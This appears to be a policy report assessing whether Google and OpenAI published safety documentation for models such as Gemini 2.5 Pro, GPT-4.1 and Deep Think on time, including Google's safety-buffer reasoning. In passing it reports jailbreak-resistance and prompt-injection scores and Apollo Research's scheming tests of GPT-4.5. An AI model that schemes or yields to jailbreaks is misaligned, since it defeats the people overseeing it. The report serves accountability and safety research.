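The first card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (version of 16 April 2025), has seven numbered pages and a cover, though Kahn and Nolan called it six pages and TIME called it eight. It lists the dangerous-capability tests from Google's safety framework among the evaluations carried out, but gives no results from them. Google promised a report on those tests "soon" and a technical report after general availability. The results it did publish mostly compared the model with an older one, Gemini 1.5 Pro. For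 instance, on an automated test, the new model's rate of breaking Google's content rules for text was 3.6 percentage points lower.

Google also disclosed in the card how it had decided to launch the model. Evaluators from outside the development team ran what the company calls assurance evaluations, which it uses for release decisions on "all models". Its Responsibility and Safety Council then reviewed the data and "made release decisions". The model therefore went through an internal release process, and the experimental label seems to have affected only what Google told the public.

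Kahn and Nolan (2025) covered the card in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. A Google spokesperson told them that any suggestion of broken commitments was "inaccurate". They also quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, who called the documentation "meager". Bankston thought the missing results suggested that Google hadn't finished its safety tests before launch. He also considered whether Google had a new policy of holding back results until a model reached all its users.

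Google's card contradicts the first suggestion in general terms. It describes tests "prior to release" but doesn't date each kind of test. The second suggestion doesn't fit the facts, because free users of the Gemini app had the model from 29 March. A policy of that kind would have required the results by then, a month before Google published them.

Doshi's account doesn't fit the dates any better. If "production launch" meant the paid preview, the card was 12 days late. If it meant general availability, the card was two months early, which is to Google's credit but shows that the company didn't need to wait until then. She also said that the safety tests were already complete. If so, Google had results for the version people were using and could have published them even though the model was still changing.

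General availability itself changed very little. Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025), in *Gemini 2.5*, told developers on 17 June that the stable model had "no changes from the 06-05 preview", so the public had already been using the same model for about 12 days. Doshi (2025), in *We're expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models*, thanked companies including Snap for having used the latest versions "in-production" for several weeks. The technical report that Google linked in the same post came 12 weeks after the launch. If a report is due only at general availability, customers can build commercial products on a model before then.

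### Gemini 2.0 Pro never left the experimental stage

The label delayed the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Pro, had no card at all. Google released 2.0 Pro as an experimental model on 5 February 2025. Google's documentation lists an earlier experimental release, with the suffix 1206, as based on Gemini 2.0 Pro, so a version was probably public from 6 December 2024. Google was retiring the model in favour of 2.5 Pro in early April 2025, as Willison noted.

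Google DeepMind correctly states, in a footnote to its list of model cards, that Google released 2.0 Pro "as an experimental model only", but this is an odd defence. By Doshi's account, the card comes with the production launch, and Google doesn't guarantee that an experimental model will reach production. If Google replaces the model first, the card never falls due, and this will happen more often the faster a company brings out new models.

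Google had test results for 2.0 Pro, which it used as a comparison when it published the dangerous-capability results for 2.5 Pro. By then it had begun to withdraw 2.0 Pro, so the results came too late for that model's users to act on them.

Google was using the experimental label before Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it didn't invent the label to get out of a difficulty over that model. Its documentation lists experimental models with date codes going back to August 2024, and its treatment of 2.0 Pro, two months before 2.5 Pro, was consistent with what Doshi described. But the practice was a poor fit for a flagship that Google was promoting to everyone.

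### The letter from UK lawmakers

On 29 August 2025 the activist group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, chief executive of London-based Google DeepMind. TIME reported that 60 parliamentarians from several parties had signed it, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures as well as MPs, peers and bishops.

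The signatories accused Google of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. They rejected the experimental label, arguing that a developer has deployed a frontier system "in every meaningful sense" once anyone on the internet can use it. They asked Google to define deployment this way and to set a specific timeline for publishing safety reports on all future models. They also asked it to name the government agencies and independent groups that test each release, and to give the dates of their tests.

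The signatories were right about deployment. It is harder to show that Google broke a promise, because the Seoul text sets no date for publishing a model's report. The signatories partly acknowledged this by asking for a timeline, which they would hardly have needed to do if Google had already agreed to one. They had a stronger case on the promise to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in testing. Google had declined to answer journalists' questions about that in the spring.

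Google told TIME that it was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those made in Seoul, and that its models had undergone rigorous checks by the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models) and other outside testers, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. In the reply as TIME quoted it, Google did not define deployment or give a timeline. Less than four weeks later, in version 3.0 of its framework, Google tied risk assessments to a model's first external deployment, but it still did not promise a public report. There is no evidence that the letter prompted the change.

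Google also told the magazine that it had given Gemini 2.5 Pro to the UK institute only after the launch on 25 March, so app subscribers had access to the model before the British government's experts did. This weakens the idea that the release was a limited experiment, because a company that wants early feedback on safety would normally go to specialist testers before the public.

### Previews that had cards

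OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 as a research preview on 27 February 2025 and published its system card the same day. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a direct competitor, came out less than a month later, and Google included GPT-4.5 in the benchmark comparison in its card. OpenAI's preview had a narrower audience at first, since only people who paid could use it. OpenAI published its card at launch even though it could have cited the preview label or the narrower audience as a reason to wait.

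Google's later practice also counts against the argument. Gemini 3 Pro came out as a preview on 18 November 2025. Google DeepMind's list gives the same date as the "updated" date for the model's card, so the card existed by launch day. In mid-2026 Google listed Gemini 3 Pro as a preview that it had shut down, and listed no stable version. If Google had waited for general availability to publish the card, this model too would have gone without one. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has a card dated 19 February 2026, and Google was still calling that model a preview months later.

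Google could answer that it distinguishes experimental models from previews, and that all of these were previews. The distinction is less convincing because both labels covered the same model in April 2025. It is also becoming less important in practice, since the only model labeled experimental in the mid-2026 list is Lyria RealTime, which generates music.

### When a limited release justifies waiting

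Developers have a good reason to let some outsiders use a model before its safety document is ready. People with different jobs and habits find faults that internal testers miss and test sets don't cover. If a company had to publish the complete document first, it might involve fewer outsiders, or involve them later, when the model is harder to change.

A card written that early may also describe a version that will soon be replaced. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (Kilpatrick, 2025) announced a new version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 6 May 2025. According to the updated card, it scored 75.6% on a coding benchmark, up from 70.4% for the March version, but its score on a mathematics competition fell from 86.7% to 83.0%. A reader who relied on the March figures in May would have been slightly misinformed.

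This second point is a better argument for short, dated cards than for no cards. Google's update of 9 May came three days after the new version and showed the results for both versions side by side. Google relied on the March results for some tests, explained why, and repeated part of the cybersecurity testing. If it could do this for a preview in May, it could have published an equally provisional document for the experimental version in March.

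The need for feedback is a better reason, but only when the developer actually limits access. Google described an enhanced reasoning mode, Deep Think, at its developer conference in May 2025. Its *Gemini 2.5* said the company would give the mode to "trusted testers" and collect their feedback before making it widely available. This is close to the process Doshi described in April, and Google did limit access to Deep Think.

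Gemini 4 Carbon also launched in stages. Google announced it on 28 October 2026, and *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) described it as Google's strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities. The first users were selected cybersecurity defenders in a programme called Fairwind, according to *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026). Google wanted their feedback so that it could adjust the model's guardrails before a broad release. Thirteen days later, on 10 November, it opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

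A public card wasn't due during that first stage, whatever Google called it. Google had chosen the users, there was a plausible safety reason to start with defenders, and nobody else could rely on the model yet. By this report's definition, Carbon launched on 10 November, so its card was due that day. Google still publicized benchmark wins during the closed stage, which is a reason to keep such stages short.

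Google announced Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November with no such closed stage. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) promoted it as "frontier-level intelligence" at a lower cost. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon for Faster Coding and Analysis* (Levytam, 2026) reported that Google was rolling it out to subscribers of two paid plans and selling it to developers at $3 per million input tokens. Those are public customers, so a preview label would not have postponed the safety document.

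In late November, Google DeepMind's list of model cards had an entry for another model in the family, Gemini 4 Argon, dated 13 October, but none for Carbon or Neon. The two may still have had cards, because Google can publish a card elsewhere or be slow to update the list. But a card missing from the list is harder for customers to find, because the list is the obvious place to look.

The label stops being a good reason to skip or delay safety documents once the developer no longer chooses who gets access, which can happen well before a model has "hundreds of millions of users". A company with 200 invited testers knows who they are, can send them its test results privately, and can cut off anyone who misuses the model. With open sign-up, it can't do any of this reliably, even if only a few thousand people have joined. By this standard, the experimental label was already inadequate for Gemini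 2.5 Pro on 25 March, when any developer could use it through AI Studio. The problem became much larger four days later, when Google extended access to free app users.

Charging for access doesn't excuse launching without a safety document, since a subscription only screens for people willing to pay. Usage limits are a weak excuse too. A cap of 25 requests a day prevents a business from running on the free version, but somebody looking for help with a dangerous experiment may need only a few answers. And if 100,000 people each used that allowance, they would send 2.5 million requests a day to a model with no published safety results.

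Long waiting lists are harder to judge. A developer might admit 50,000 applicants in batches over a month, checking only that each has a valid email address. It has technically selected these users, but it knows almost nothing about them and is unlikely to brief them privately. Such a release is effectively public, and the developer should publish at least a short interim card when the first batch gets access. If it screens applicants properly, as a programme for cyber defenders presumably does, it can reasonably wait until it releases the model to everyone else.

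## The claim that a model is not a frontier model

A developer can release a model to every customer, with no experimental label, and still decide that it isn't powerful enough to need a safety document. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 in April 2025 on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. The claim was true in at least one sense, because GPT-4.1 was weaker than OpenAI's best reasoning models. Whether it justified skipping the system card depends on what "frontier" means and whether a weaker model can still behave in ways its users need to know about.

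### GPT-4.1 from the API to ChatGPT

On 14 April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, mini and nano. At first they were available only through OpenAI's API, the paid service developers use to build its models into other products. The launch post, *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, has 28 rows of benchmark results comparing the new models with five older ones. None of the rows concerns safety, and OpenAI didn't mention safety tests elsewhere in the post.

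OpenAI also announced that it would switch off GPT-4.5 in the API on 14 July, because GPT-4.1 did as well or better on many key capabilities for much less money. Developers who relied on GPT-4.5 therefore had three months to move off a model that had a system card, and the replacement OpenAI offered them had none.

OpenAI told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" and would get no separate system card. In a fuller answer later that month, reported in CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, a spokesperson cited the Preparedness Framework's rule on deployments with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" and the 2023 pledge on models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The framework passage comes from version 2, which was not yet in force when OpenAI launched GPT-4.1.

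The model's audience grew quickly. On 8 May GitHub (2025) began replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the default model in Copilot, its coding assistant. On 14 May OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying subscribers. VentureBeat reported that GPT-4.1 mini also replaced GPT-4o mini as the default small model for all users, including those on the free plan. Michelle Pokrass, one of the research leads, wrote that OpenAI had planned to offer GPT-4.1 only in the API, but users had asked for it in ChatGPT.

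Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, defended the decision the same day in an X post quoted in Windows Central's *Am I crazy or is GPT-4.1 the best model for coding?*. He argued that GPT-4.1 added no new modalities (kinds of input or output, such as audio) or ways of interacting with it, and "doesn't surpass o3 in intelligence". He said the safety considerations, "while substantial, are different from frontier models". That is a reasonable argument for a different kind of document, but if the considerations were substantial, it is hard to see why OpenAI had published nothing about them for a month.

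The ChatGPT release also weakened OpenAI's position under its own rules. In version 2 of the framework, which was in force by 14 May, OpenAI promised to publish test results for "major deployments". It was unclear whether an API-only model counted as one, but a new default for every ChatGPT user almost certainly did.

### Four meanings of "frontier"

"Frontier model" can mean a model that is stronger than any other public model, stronger than the developer's other models, above a capability threshold, or trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. OpenAI relied on three of these meanings within about a month. The 2023 pledge compares a model with those of the whole industry, the framework passage is about capability thresholds, and Heidecke compared GPT-4.1 with another OpenAI model.

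The launch post provides most of the evidence. The figures below are percentages, and those for o1 and o3-mini come from their high-effort settings.

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 54.6 | 33.2 | 38.0 | 41.0 | 49.3 |
| Aider polyglot, diff format (editing code) | 52.9 | 18.2 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 60.4 |
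| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 66.3 | 46.0 | 69.5 | 75.7 | 77.2 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 48.1 | 13.1 | 36.7 | 74.3 | 87.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 90.2 | 85.7 | 90.8 | 91.8 | 86.9 |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini aren't in the table because they came out two days later. Like o1 and o3-mini, they are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

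GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model compared with the whole industry. The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which OpenAI had left out of its comparison, reportedly reached 70% on SWE-bench Verified. heise online's *GPT-4.1 is here* also put GPT-4.1 behind Google's and Anthropic's models in coding. GPT-4.1 did set a record for understanding long videos, but the pledge concerns models that are more powerful "overall". By this industry-wide standard, OpenAI's claim holds if the frontier moves as better models are released. If the pledge fixed the frontier at July 2023, GPT-4.1 was well past it, since it beat GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, which the pledge names as an example.

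The comparison with OpenAI's other models is closer. On launch day GPT-4.1 had the best SWE-bench Verified score of any model in the table, five points ahead of o3-mini. It trailed o1 on the other four benchmarks, by a wide margin in mathematics. Heidecke's statement about o3 is plausible, because the older reasoning models already beat GPT-4.1 comfortably in science and mathematics. OpenAI had announced strong scores for o3 in December 2024, so it could have made the comparison at launch, but on 14 April outsiders couldn't yet test o3.

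OpenAI published no dangerous-capability results for GPT-4.1, so we can only compare it with OpenAI's capability thresholds indirectly. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that neither model reached the High threshold for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. If o3 was stronger than GPT-4.1 in all three areas, as it probably was, GPT-4.1 was below High too. The older framework, still in force on 14 April, also covered persuasion, and GPT-4.5 had been rated a medium risk there. The o3 card can't be used to judge GPT-4.1 on persuasion, because version 2 of the framework dropped that category a day later.

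If a frontier model is one that reaches the High threshold, then o3 wasn't a frontier model either, yet OpenAI published a card for it. So OpenAI wasn't using this definition to decide which models got cards in April 2025.

There isn't enough evidence to judge whether GPT-4.1 was a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. Californian law later set a threshold of 10^26 operations, but OpenAI did not disclose a figure for GPT-4.1 at launch. The low price suggests a smaller model than GPT-4.5, though this is weak evidence because OpenAI attributed the price to running its models more efficiently, which is unrelated to how much computation it used for training.

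OpenAI had a fairly steady working definition of a frontier model, as one that goes beyond the best OpenAI already has. Size doesn't seem to have been the test. In the first GPT-4.5 system card, dated 27 February 2025, OpenAI (2025) called the model its "largest" yet but wrote that it "is not a frontier model", because it brought no "net-new frontier capabilities" beyond those of the reasoning models and did worse than o1, o3-mini and deep research (a research agent) on most of the framework's tests. Heidecke reasoned similarly about GPT-4.1 in May.

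### Weaker models that did get cards

But OpenAI had never treated this definition as a reason to skip the system card. It described GPT-4.5 as "not a frontier model" in a full system card published on launch day.

That card shows how much a developer can have to report about such a model. OpenAI tested GPT-4.5 for harmful answers, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), false statements and social bias. Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI, tested it for scheming. METR had access to an earlier version for seven days and estimated that it could complete tasks that take a person about 30 minutes, with a 50% success rate. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group rated the model a medium risk overall, partly because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. A customer told only that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model would probably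 not have guessed that it had this rating.

OpenAI could distinguish the two cases by saying that GPT-4.5 was an experiment in scale that might have produced surprises, whereas GPT-4.1 was a cheaper model built for everyday work. But o3-mini was also small and cheap, and OpenAI published a card for it in early 2025, rating it medium in three of the four risk categories and low in cybersecurity. One could reply that o3-mini was at OpenAI's frontier in some respects, since it beat the larger o1 at competition mathematics and on SWE-bench Verified. If leading on particular benchmarks was enough for o3-mini, GPT-4.1's lead on SWE-bench Verified should have counted too.

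CyberScoop treated GPT-4.1 as a fine-tuned model, meaning an existing model that has been trained further, and noted that OpenAI had published safety reports for earlier fine-tuned models. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that people could disagree about whether such models need testing. He thought it was better for OpenAI to drop a commitment to test them than to keep it and not follow it, but he wanted the company to say more clearly that it had backed off. His view seems fair. OpenAI was entitled to change its practice, but it attributed the missing card simply to GPT-4.1's strength, which made the change look like the application of an old rule.

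OpenAI soon went back to documenting small models. The GPT-5 card of August 2025 covers the mini and nano versions and lists GPT-4.1 nano as the predecessor of the smallest one. That October, OpenAI published *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), a safety report on two specialised models for classifying content. It has sections on disallowed content, jailbreaks, instruction-following conflicts and hallucinations. These models are a weaker comparison, because OpenAI published their weights and cannot take them back if something goes wrong. Still, they had a far narrower use than GPT-4.1.

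In 2026 it became routine for OpenAI's system cards to cover models other than the flagship. The *GPT‑5.5 Instant System Card* covers a fast model that wasn't the flagship. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, covers the flagship, Sol, together with the cheaper Terra and the cheapest model, Luna. By November OpenAI's *Deployment safety* web page listed an addendum to a card for GPT-6 Luna.

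OpenAI also had a stronger reason to document small models by then. It treats GPT-5.6 Luna as High capability in both cybersecurity and biology, a level that o3, its new flagship reasoning model in April 2025, had not reached in either area. A developer may treat a model as High partly out of caution, so this doesn't prove that Luna is that dangerous. It still shows why "not a frontier model" is a poor guide to risk, because the phrase only compares a model with its contemporaries, and models as a whole are getting more capable.

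Google and OpenAI have exempted almost opposite kinds of models. Google has published model cards for its Flash and Flash-Lite models, which are smaller and cheaper than its Pro models. In early 2025 it documented Gemini 2.0 Flash but not the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro, which it called experimental. OpenAI documented GPT-4.5, which it called a research preview, but skipped GPT-4.1, which it considered too weak to need a card. Gemini 2.0 Pro would have had a card under OpenAI's practice, and GPT-4.1 would have had one under Google's.

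### Capability and behaviour

OpenAI's argument also depends on the premise that once a company has tested a stronger model, testing a weaker one will reveal nothing new about safety. This is reasonable for many dangerous capabilities. If o3 knows more biology than GPT-4.1 and can apply it better, but still can't give much help to somebody building a weapon, then GPT-4.1 can't either.

Even for capabilities, an overall ranking can hide differences between skills. GPT-4.1 ranked much higher among OpenAI's models in software engineering than in mathematics. GPT-4.5 had solved only 2% of professional-level hacking exercises when OpenAI rated it a low risk for cyberattacks. GPT-4.1 then scored 16.6 points higher than GPT-4.5 on SWE-bench Verified. That doesn't mean it was better at hacking, but a careful tester would rerun the hacking exercises after a gain like that. If OpenAI did so, it didn't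 publish the results at launch.

The premise is much weaker for a model's tendencies, such as how readily it deceives people or complies with harmful requests. These depend heavily on how the developer trained the model to respond, so a less capable model can be easier to misuse. OpenAI's scores for GPT-4.1, which it published on 14 May on a new web page called the Safety Evaluations Hub, show this. The table compares the scores that VentureBeat took from the Hub with those for three older models in the February card for GPT-4.5. A perfect score is 1.

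| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoiding unsafe answers, standard set | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Avoiding unsafe answers, harder set | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by human testers | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Resisting jailbreaks in StrongReject | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Obeying the system's instructions over the user's | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

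OpenAI changes both its models and its tests over time, so small differences between the last column and the others mean little. GPT-4.1 scores much like GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on most rows, but it did worse than both models it was replacing on StrongReject, an academic benchmark. OpenAI's StrongReject score for each prompt counts only the most effective tenth of the jailbreak techniques, so it is close to a worst case. VentureBeat noted that GPT-4.1 also scored below GPT-4o mini, an older and much less capable model, on the Hub. A low score doesn't mean that ordinary users would see harmful answers, and GPT-4.1 did well against human-written jailbreaks. But a company planning to offer GPT-4.1 to the public would have wanted to see both jailbreak results.

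Among the older models, too, GPT-4.5 was stronger than GPT-4o on every benchmark in the capability table but slightly less resistant to StrongReject, and o1 was far more resistant than either. Nobody could have worked out GPT-4.1's StrongReject score from its intelligence ranking or found it in o3's system card.

Some tendencies seem to increase with capability. Apollo Research scored GPT-4.5 between GPT-4o and o1 on its scheming tests, as one would expect from their reasoning ability. Scheming takes planning, so a weaker model may be worse at it. For a risk like that, good results from a stronger model are some reassurance about a weaker one.

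More recent results are also mixed. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reported how well each of three models resisted prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads) during searches and calls to other software. Terra, the middle model, did best at 0.946, followed by the flagship Sol at 0.910 and Luna, the cheapest, at 0.897. A customer choosing between them therefore needs a score for each model.

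### What the Hub covered

OpenAI's system cards report results at launch. The Hub was a useful addition because OpenAI can update it as its models and tests change, and because readers can compare several models on one page. eWeek reported that scores for obeying system instructions over user instructions ranged from 0.50 to 0.85 across OpenAI's models, so GPT-4.1's 0.71 was somewhat above the middle.

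OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) was an incomplete substitute for a system card. It covered four kinds of test, all on text: disallowed content, jailbreaks, hallucinations and conflicts between instructions. GPT-4.1 can also interpret images, and OpenAI had advertised its results on image benchmarks. The Hub had nothing on biological or cyber risks. It also had no separate category for safety at very long input lengths, although GPT-4.1 can take in a million tokens at once, about eight times as many as GPT-4o. Heidecke was right that a longer input isn't a new modality, but OpenAI had found that the model became less accurate as inputs grew. Its score on one retrieval test fell from 57.2% at 128,000 tokens to 46.3% at a million. An obvious next question is whether it also became easier to manipulate.

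Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* raised the more general concern that OpenAI both runs the tests and chooses which results to share. The same is true of most system cards, but in a card the developer usually also explains how it interpreted the results and why it went ahead with the launch. OpenAI called the Hub a "snapshot" and advised readers to consider it alongside its system cards and framework assessments, but GPT-4.1 had no system card.

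GPT-4.1's safety document came 30 days after launch if the Hub counts as one. Otherwise, the model had none for the whole time it was in ChatGPT. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and made no change to the API at that time.

### Documentation in proportion to risk

The best defense of OpenAI is that documentation should be proportionate to risk. Testers' time is limited, and in the week of 14 April 2025 OpenAI was also launching o3 and o4-mini, which were more capable and more likely to be dangerous. Writing a long system card for every minor model would take staff away from the models that matter most, and readers might miss an important warning among dozens of routine reports. GPT-4.1 probably added little to the risk of a catastrophe, given what was already on the market.

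I think this reply succeeds against anyone who wanted OpenAI to give GPT-4.1 the same treatment as o3.

The claim that a model is not a frontier model doesn't justify publishing no safety document. A low-risk model needs only a shorter document, but readers can't tell that the risk is low until the developer explains how it knows.

Risk also depends on how many people use a model and what they use it for. Dominik Jurinčić, a data scientist at the security company SplxAI, told CyberScoop that he expected many businesses to move to GPT-4.1 because OpenAI had marketed it as a sort of successor to GPT-4o, its most popular model among companies. A modest weakness in a model that thousands of businesses build on can do more total harm than a serious weakness in a model that few people can afford.

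OpenAI's 2026 GPT-5.6 card is an example of proportionate documentation. It covers three models, and OpenAI did more work on the strongest, Sol. For example, OpenAI used past ChatGPT conversations to predict how often Sol would give disallowed answers, but didn't do this for Terra or Luna. It still published risk classifications and many of the test results for all three.

A single page would have been enough for GPT-4.1. OpenAI could have defined "frontier model" and named the models it was comparing GPT-4.1 with. It could have said whether it had run the biological and cyber tests on GPT-4.1 or inferred the answer from o3, and whether the safeguards around GPT-4o also applied to the new model. It could also have included the five rows of scores in the table above, with the date of the tests.

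OpenAI says it uses the Hub's evaluations internally when making decisions about safety and deployment. If it ran them on GPT-4.1 before launch, it could have published the scores with little extra work by adding five rows to the 28 in the launch post. If it ran them only after launch, customers had good reason to want to know that.

With that page, a business using GPT-4o would have learned on 14 April that the proposed replacement was weaker against the most effective jailbreaks. It could have added its own filters or waited before switching. The page would not have revealed everything SplxAI found by testing a chatbot with its own detailed safety instructions, but outside testers would have known where to start, and critics could have challenged specific judgements. For example, a critic who doubted that o3's results settled the cyber risk could have pointed to the jump in GPT-4.1's coding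 score and asked OpenAI to run the hacking exercises.

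## Updates and new modes of a model already documented

Developers keep changing their models after publishing a safety document, and they don't always publish another one. They can argue that their test results for the earlier version still apply because the new version differs only a little.

Developers often have good reason to argue that test results from an earlier version of a model carry over to a later one, and testing would be hard to organise otherwise. They produce many versions in the weeks before a launch, so testers often have to work on one that isn't final. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) uses the argument carefully. Google ran its full tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. It then compared the two versions on general capability tests, found no material change, and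 ran some further CBRN tests on the final version as a precaution. Sceptics can question that comparison, but the report tells them which version Google tested and why Google thought the results carried over.

A company that says only that its existing evaluations apply has not reported how the new version or mode compares with the one it tested. The evaluations may still apply, depending on what the company changed.

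### What an update can change

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training, so a new checkpoint has different weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights too, usually to improve a particular skill or style of answer. A developer can also keep the same weights and let the model use more computation on each answer, for instance by working on several solutions at once. Or it can give the same model new tools or offer it to new users.

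| Change | New weights? | What the old tests may miss | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New checkpoint | Yes | Any capability or behaviour | Gemini 3.1 Pro, based on Gemini 3 Pro |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Mainly behaviour and the targeted skill | GPT-4o update of April 2025 |
| More computation per answer | No | Tasks the model can do only with longer thought | OpenAI's o3-pro |
| New tools or access | No | What the tool makes possible, and who might misuse the model | GPT-4.1's move from the API to ChatGPT |

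One release can combine several of these changes. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (1 August 2025) describes extra training as well as parallel thinking in Deep Think, Google's enhanced reasoning mode, though the mode sounds like a setting that just makes a model think for longer. Deep Think scored 34.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 60.7% on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, compared with 31.6%.

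Google ran full evaluations on the Deep Think mode because of its "exceptional differences" from the 2.5 Pro models it had already tested. The new finding was that the mode had enough CBRN knowledge to reach Google's alert threshold, and Google couldn't yet rule out that it had reached the capability threshold above it. Google added safeguards as a precaution and published the results in the mode's own card. Later analysis, which Google DeepMind reported that November, confirmed that the mode had not reached the capability threshold. If Google had assumed that the tests of 2.5 Pro covered Deep Think, it would have missed the warning.

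### Google's safety buffer

Google has a general argument for not testing every version in full, which it sets out in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). It runs as follows:

1. For each severe harm, Google sets an alert threshold some way below the capability threshold, which leaves a safety buffer between them.
2. It tests its models at regular intervals.
3. If a frontier model is below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the capability threshold.
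4. If Google detects a significant jump in capability, it tests again without waiting for the next round.

The third step depends on how fast models improve. Call the alert threshold A, the capability threshold L, the growth rate of capability g, and the time between tests T. In the worst case a model is just below A when Google tests it, and by the next round its successors have gained gT. Google can be sure that they are still below L only if

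gT < L − A.

Suppose that Google measures a dangerous skill on a scale of 0 to 100, with the capability threshold L at 80 and A at 60, and tests every six months. If models gain 3 points a month, they gain 18 between tests, which is less than the 20-point buffer. The successor to a model that scored 59 would then be at 77 at the next test. At 5 points a month, the successor would be at 89 and would have passed L a little over four months after the first test.

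Google could fix this by testing every three months, which would cut the gain between tests to 15 points, or by lowering the alert threshold to 45, which would widen the buffer to 35. Google DeepMind says version 3.0 of its framework allows both remedies if progress becomes too fast for the buffer.

Neither remedy helps much against a sudden jump. If a new training method adds J points at once, the condition becomes gT + J < L − A. With the original numbers, this holds only if the jump is less than 2 points. A jump of 25 would take a model from 59 to 84 on the day the new version came out, however slow progress had been until then.

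People disagree about how likely such jumps are. In *On Google's Safety Plan*, the blogger thezvi argues that steady growth isn't a safe assumption, because GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all looked like fairly sudden advances to outsiders. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic lists sudden changes in capability with scale among the limitations of its own safety argument. Google's fourth step is meant to deal with such jumps. After a large one, Google can't use the buffer as a reason not to test, because its own argument calls for a test then.

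By early 2026 the buffer also no longer covered cyberattacks, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro had both reached the alert threshold for them. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in one version of Google's cyber benchmark, but in a newer version it solved none of the 13 from start to finish. Once a model is past the alert threshold, Google can find out how close the next model is to the capability threshold only by testing it directly.

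Google had also changed its alert threshold for CBRN risks. Gemini 3 Pro was below the alert threshold that 2.5 Deep Think had reached, although it did better than that model on one set of laboratory biology questions. Google said its revised framework was better calibrated to real-world harm. That may well be an improvement, but when thresholds change between models, outsiders can't easily tell how much of the buffer is left. The 3.1 Pro card also doesn't give the growth rate, the testing interval or the size of the buffer, so readers can't check the calculation.

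### The Deep Think update of February 2026

When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, it held back the first Deep Think mode for Gemini 3 for further safety testing, as AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* noted. Google released the mode on 4 December to subscribers of AI Ultra, its top consumer plan, according to eWeek's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 3 Deep Think to AI Ultra Users* (2025).

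Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reports in two sentences that safety tests with Deep Think switched on gave results "consistent with the original Gemini 3 Pro assessment". The card is dated November 2025, before the mode came out, and doesn't specify when Google added those sentences or which version of Deep Think they describe.

On 12 February 2026 Google released an upgrade to its Deep Think mode, which its post *Gemini 3 Deep Think* called "major". Ultra subscribers got it that day in the Gemini app, and selected researchers, engineers and companies could use Deep Think through the API for the first time. The post describes how scientists had used the mode and lists its benchmark scores, but doesn't mention safety testing. A companion document, Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), explains how Google tested reasoning, mathematics, code, physics and chemistry,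 but has no safety results. Google advertised gold-medal-level results on the written part of the International Chemistry Olympiad, which would be a good reason to rerun the chemical-weapons tests.

The scores below come from that post, from Doshi's *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (2025), and from The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think for complex science and engineering*.

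| Benchmark | Gemini 3 Pro | Deep Think, December | Deep Think, February |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-2 (unfamiliar logic puzzles) | 31.1% | 45.1% | 84.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | Not compared here | 41.0% | 48.4% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, Elo rating) | 2,512 | Not compared here | 3,455 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 81.0% | Not compared here | 81.5% |

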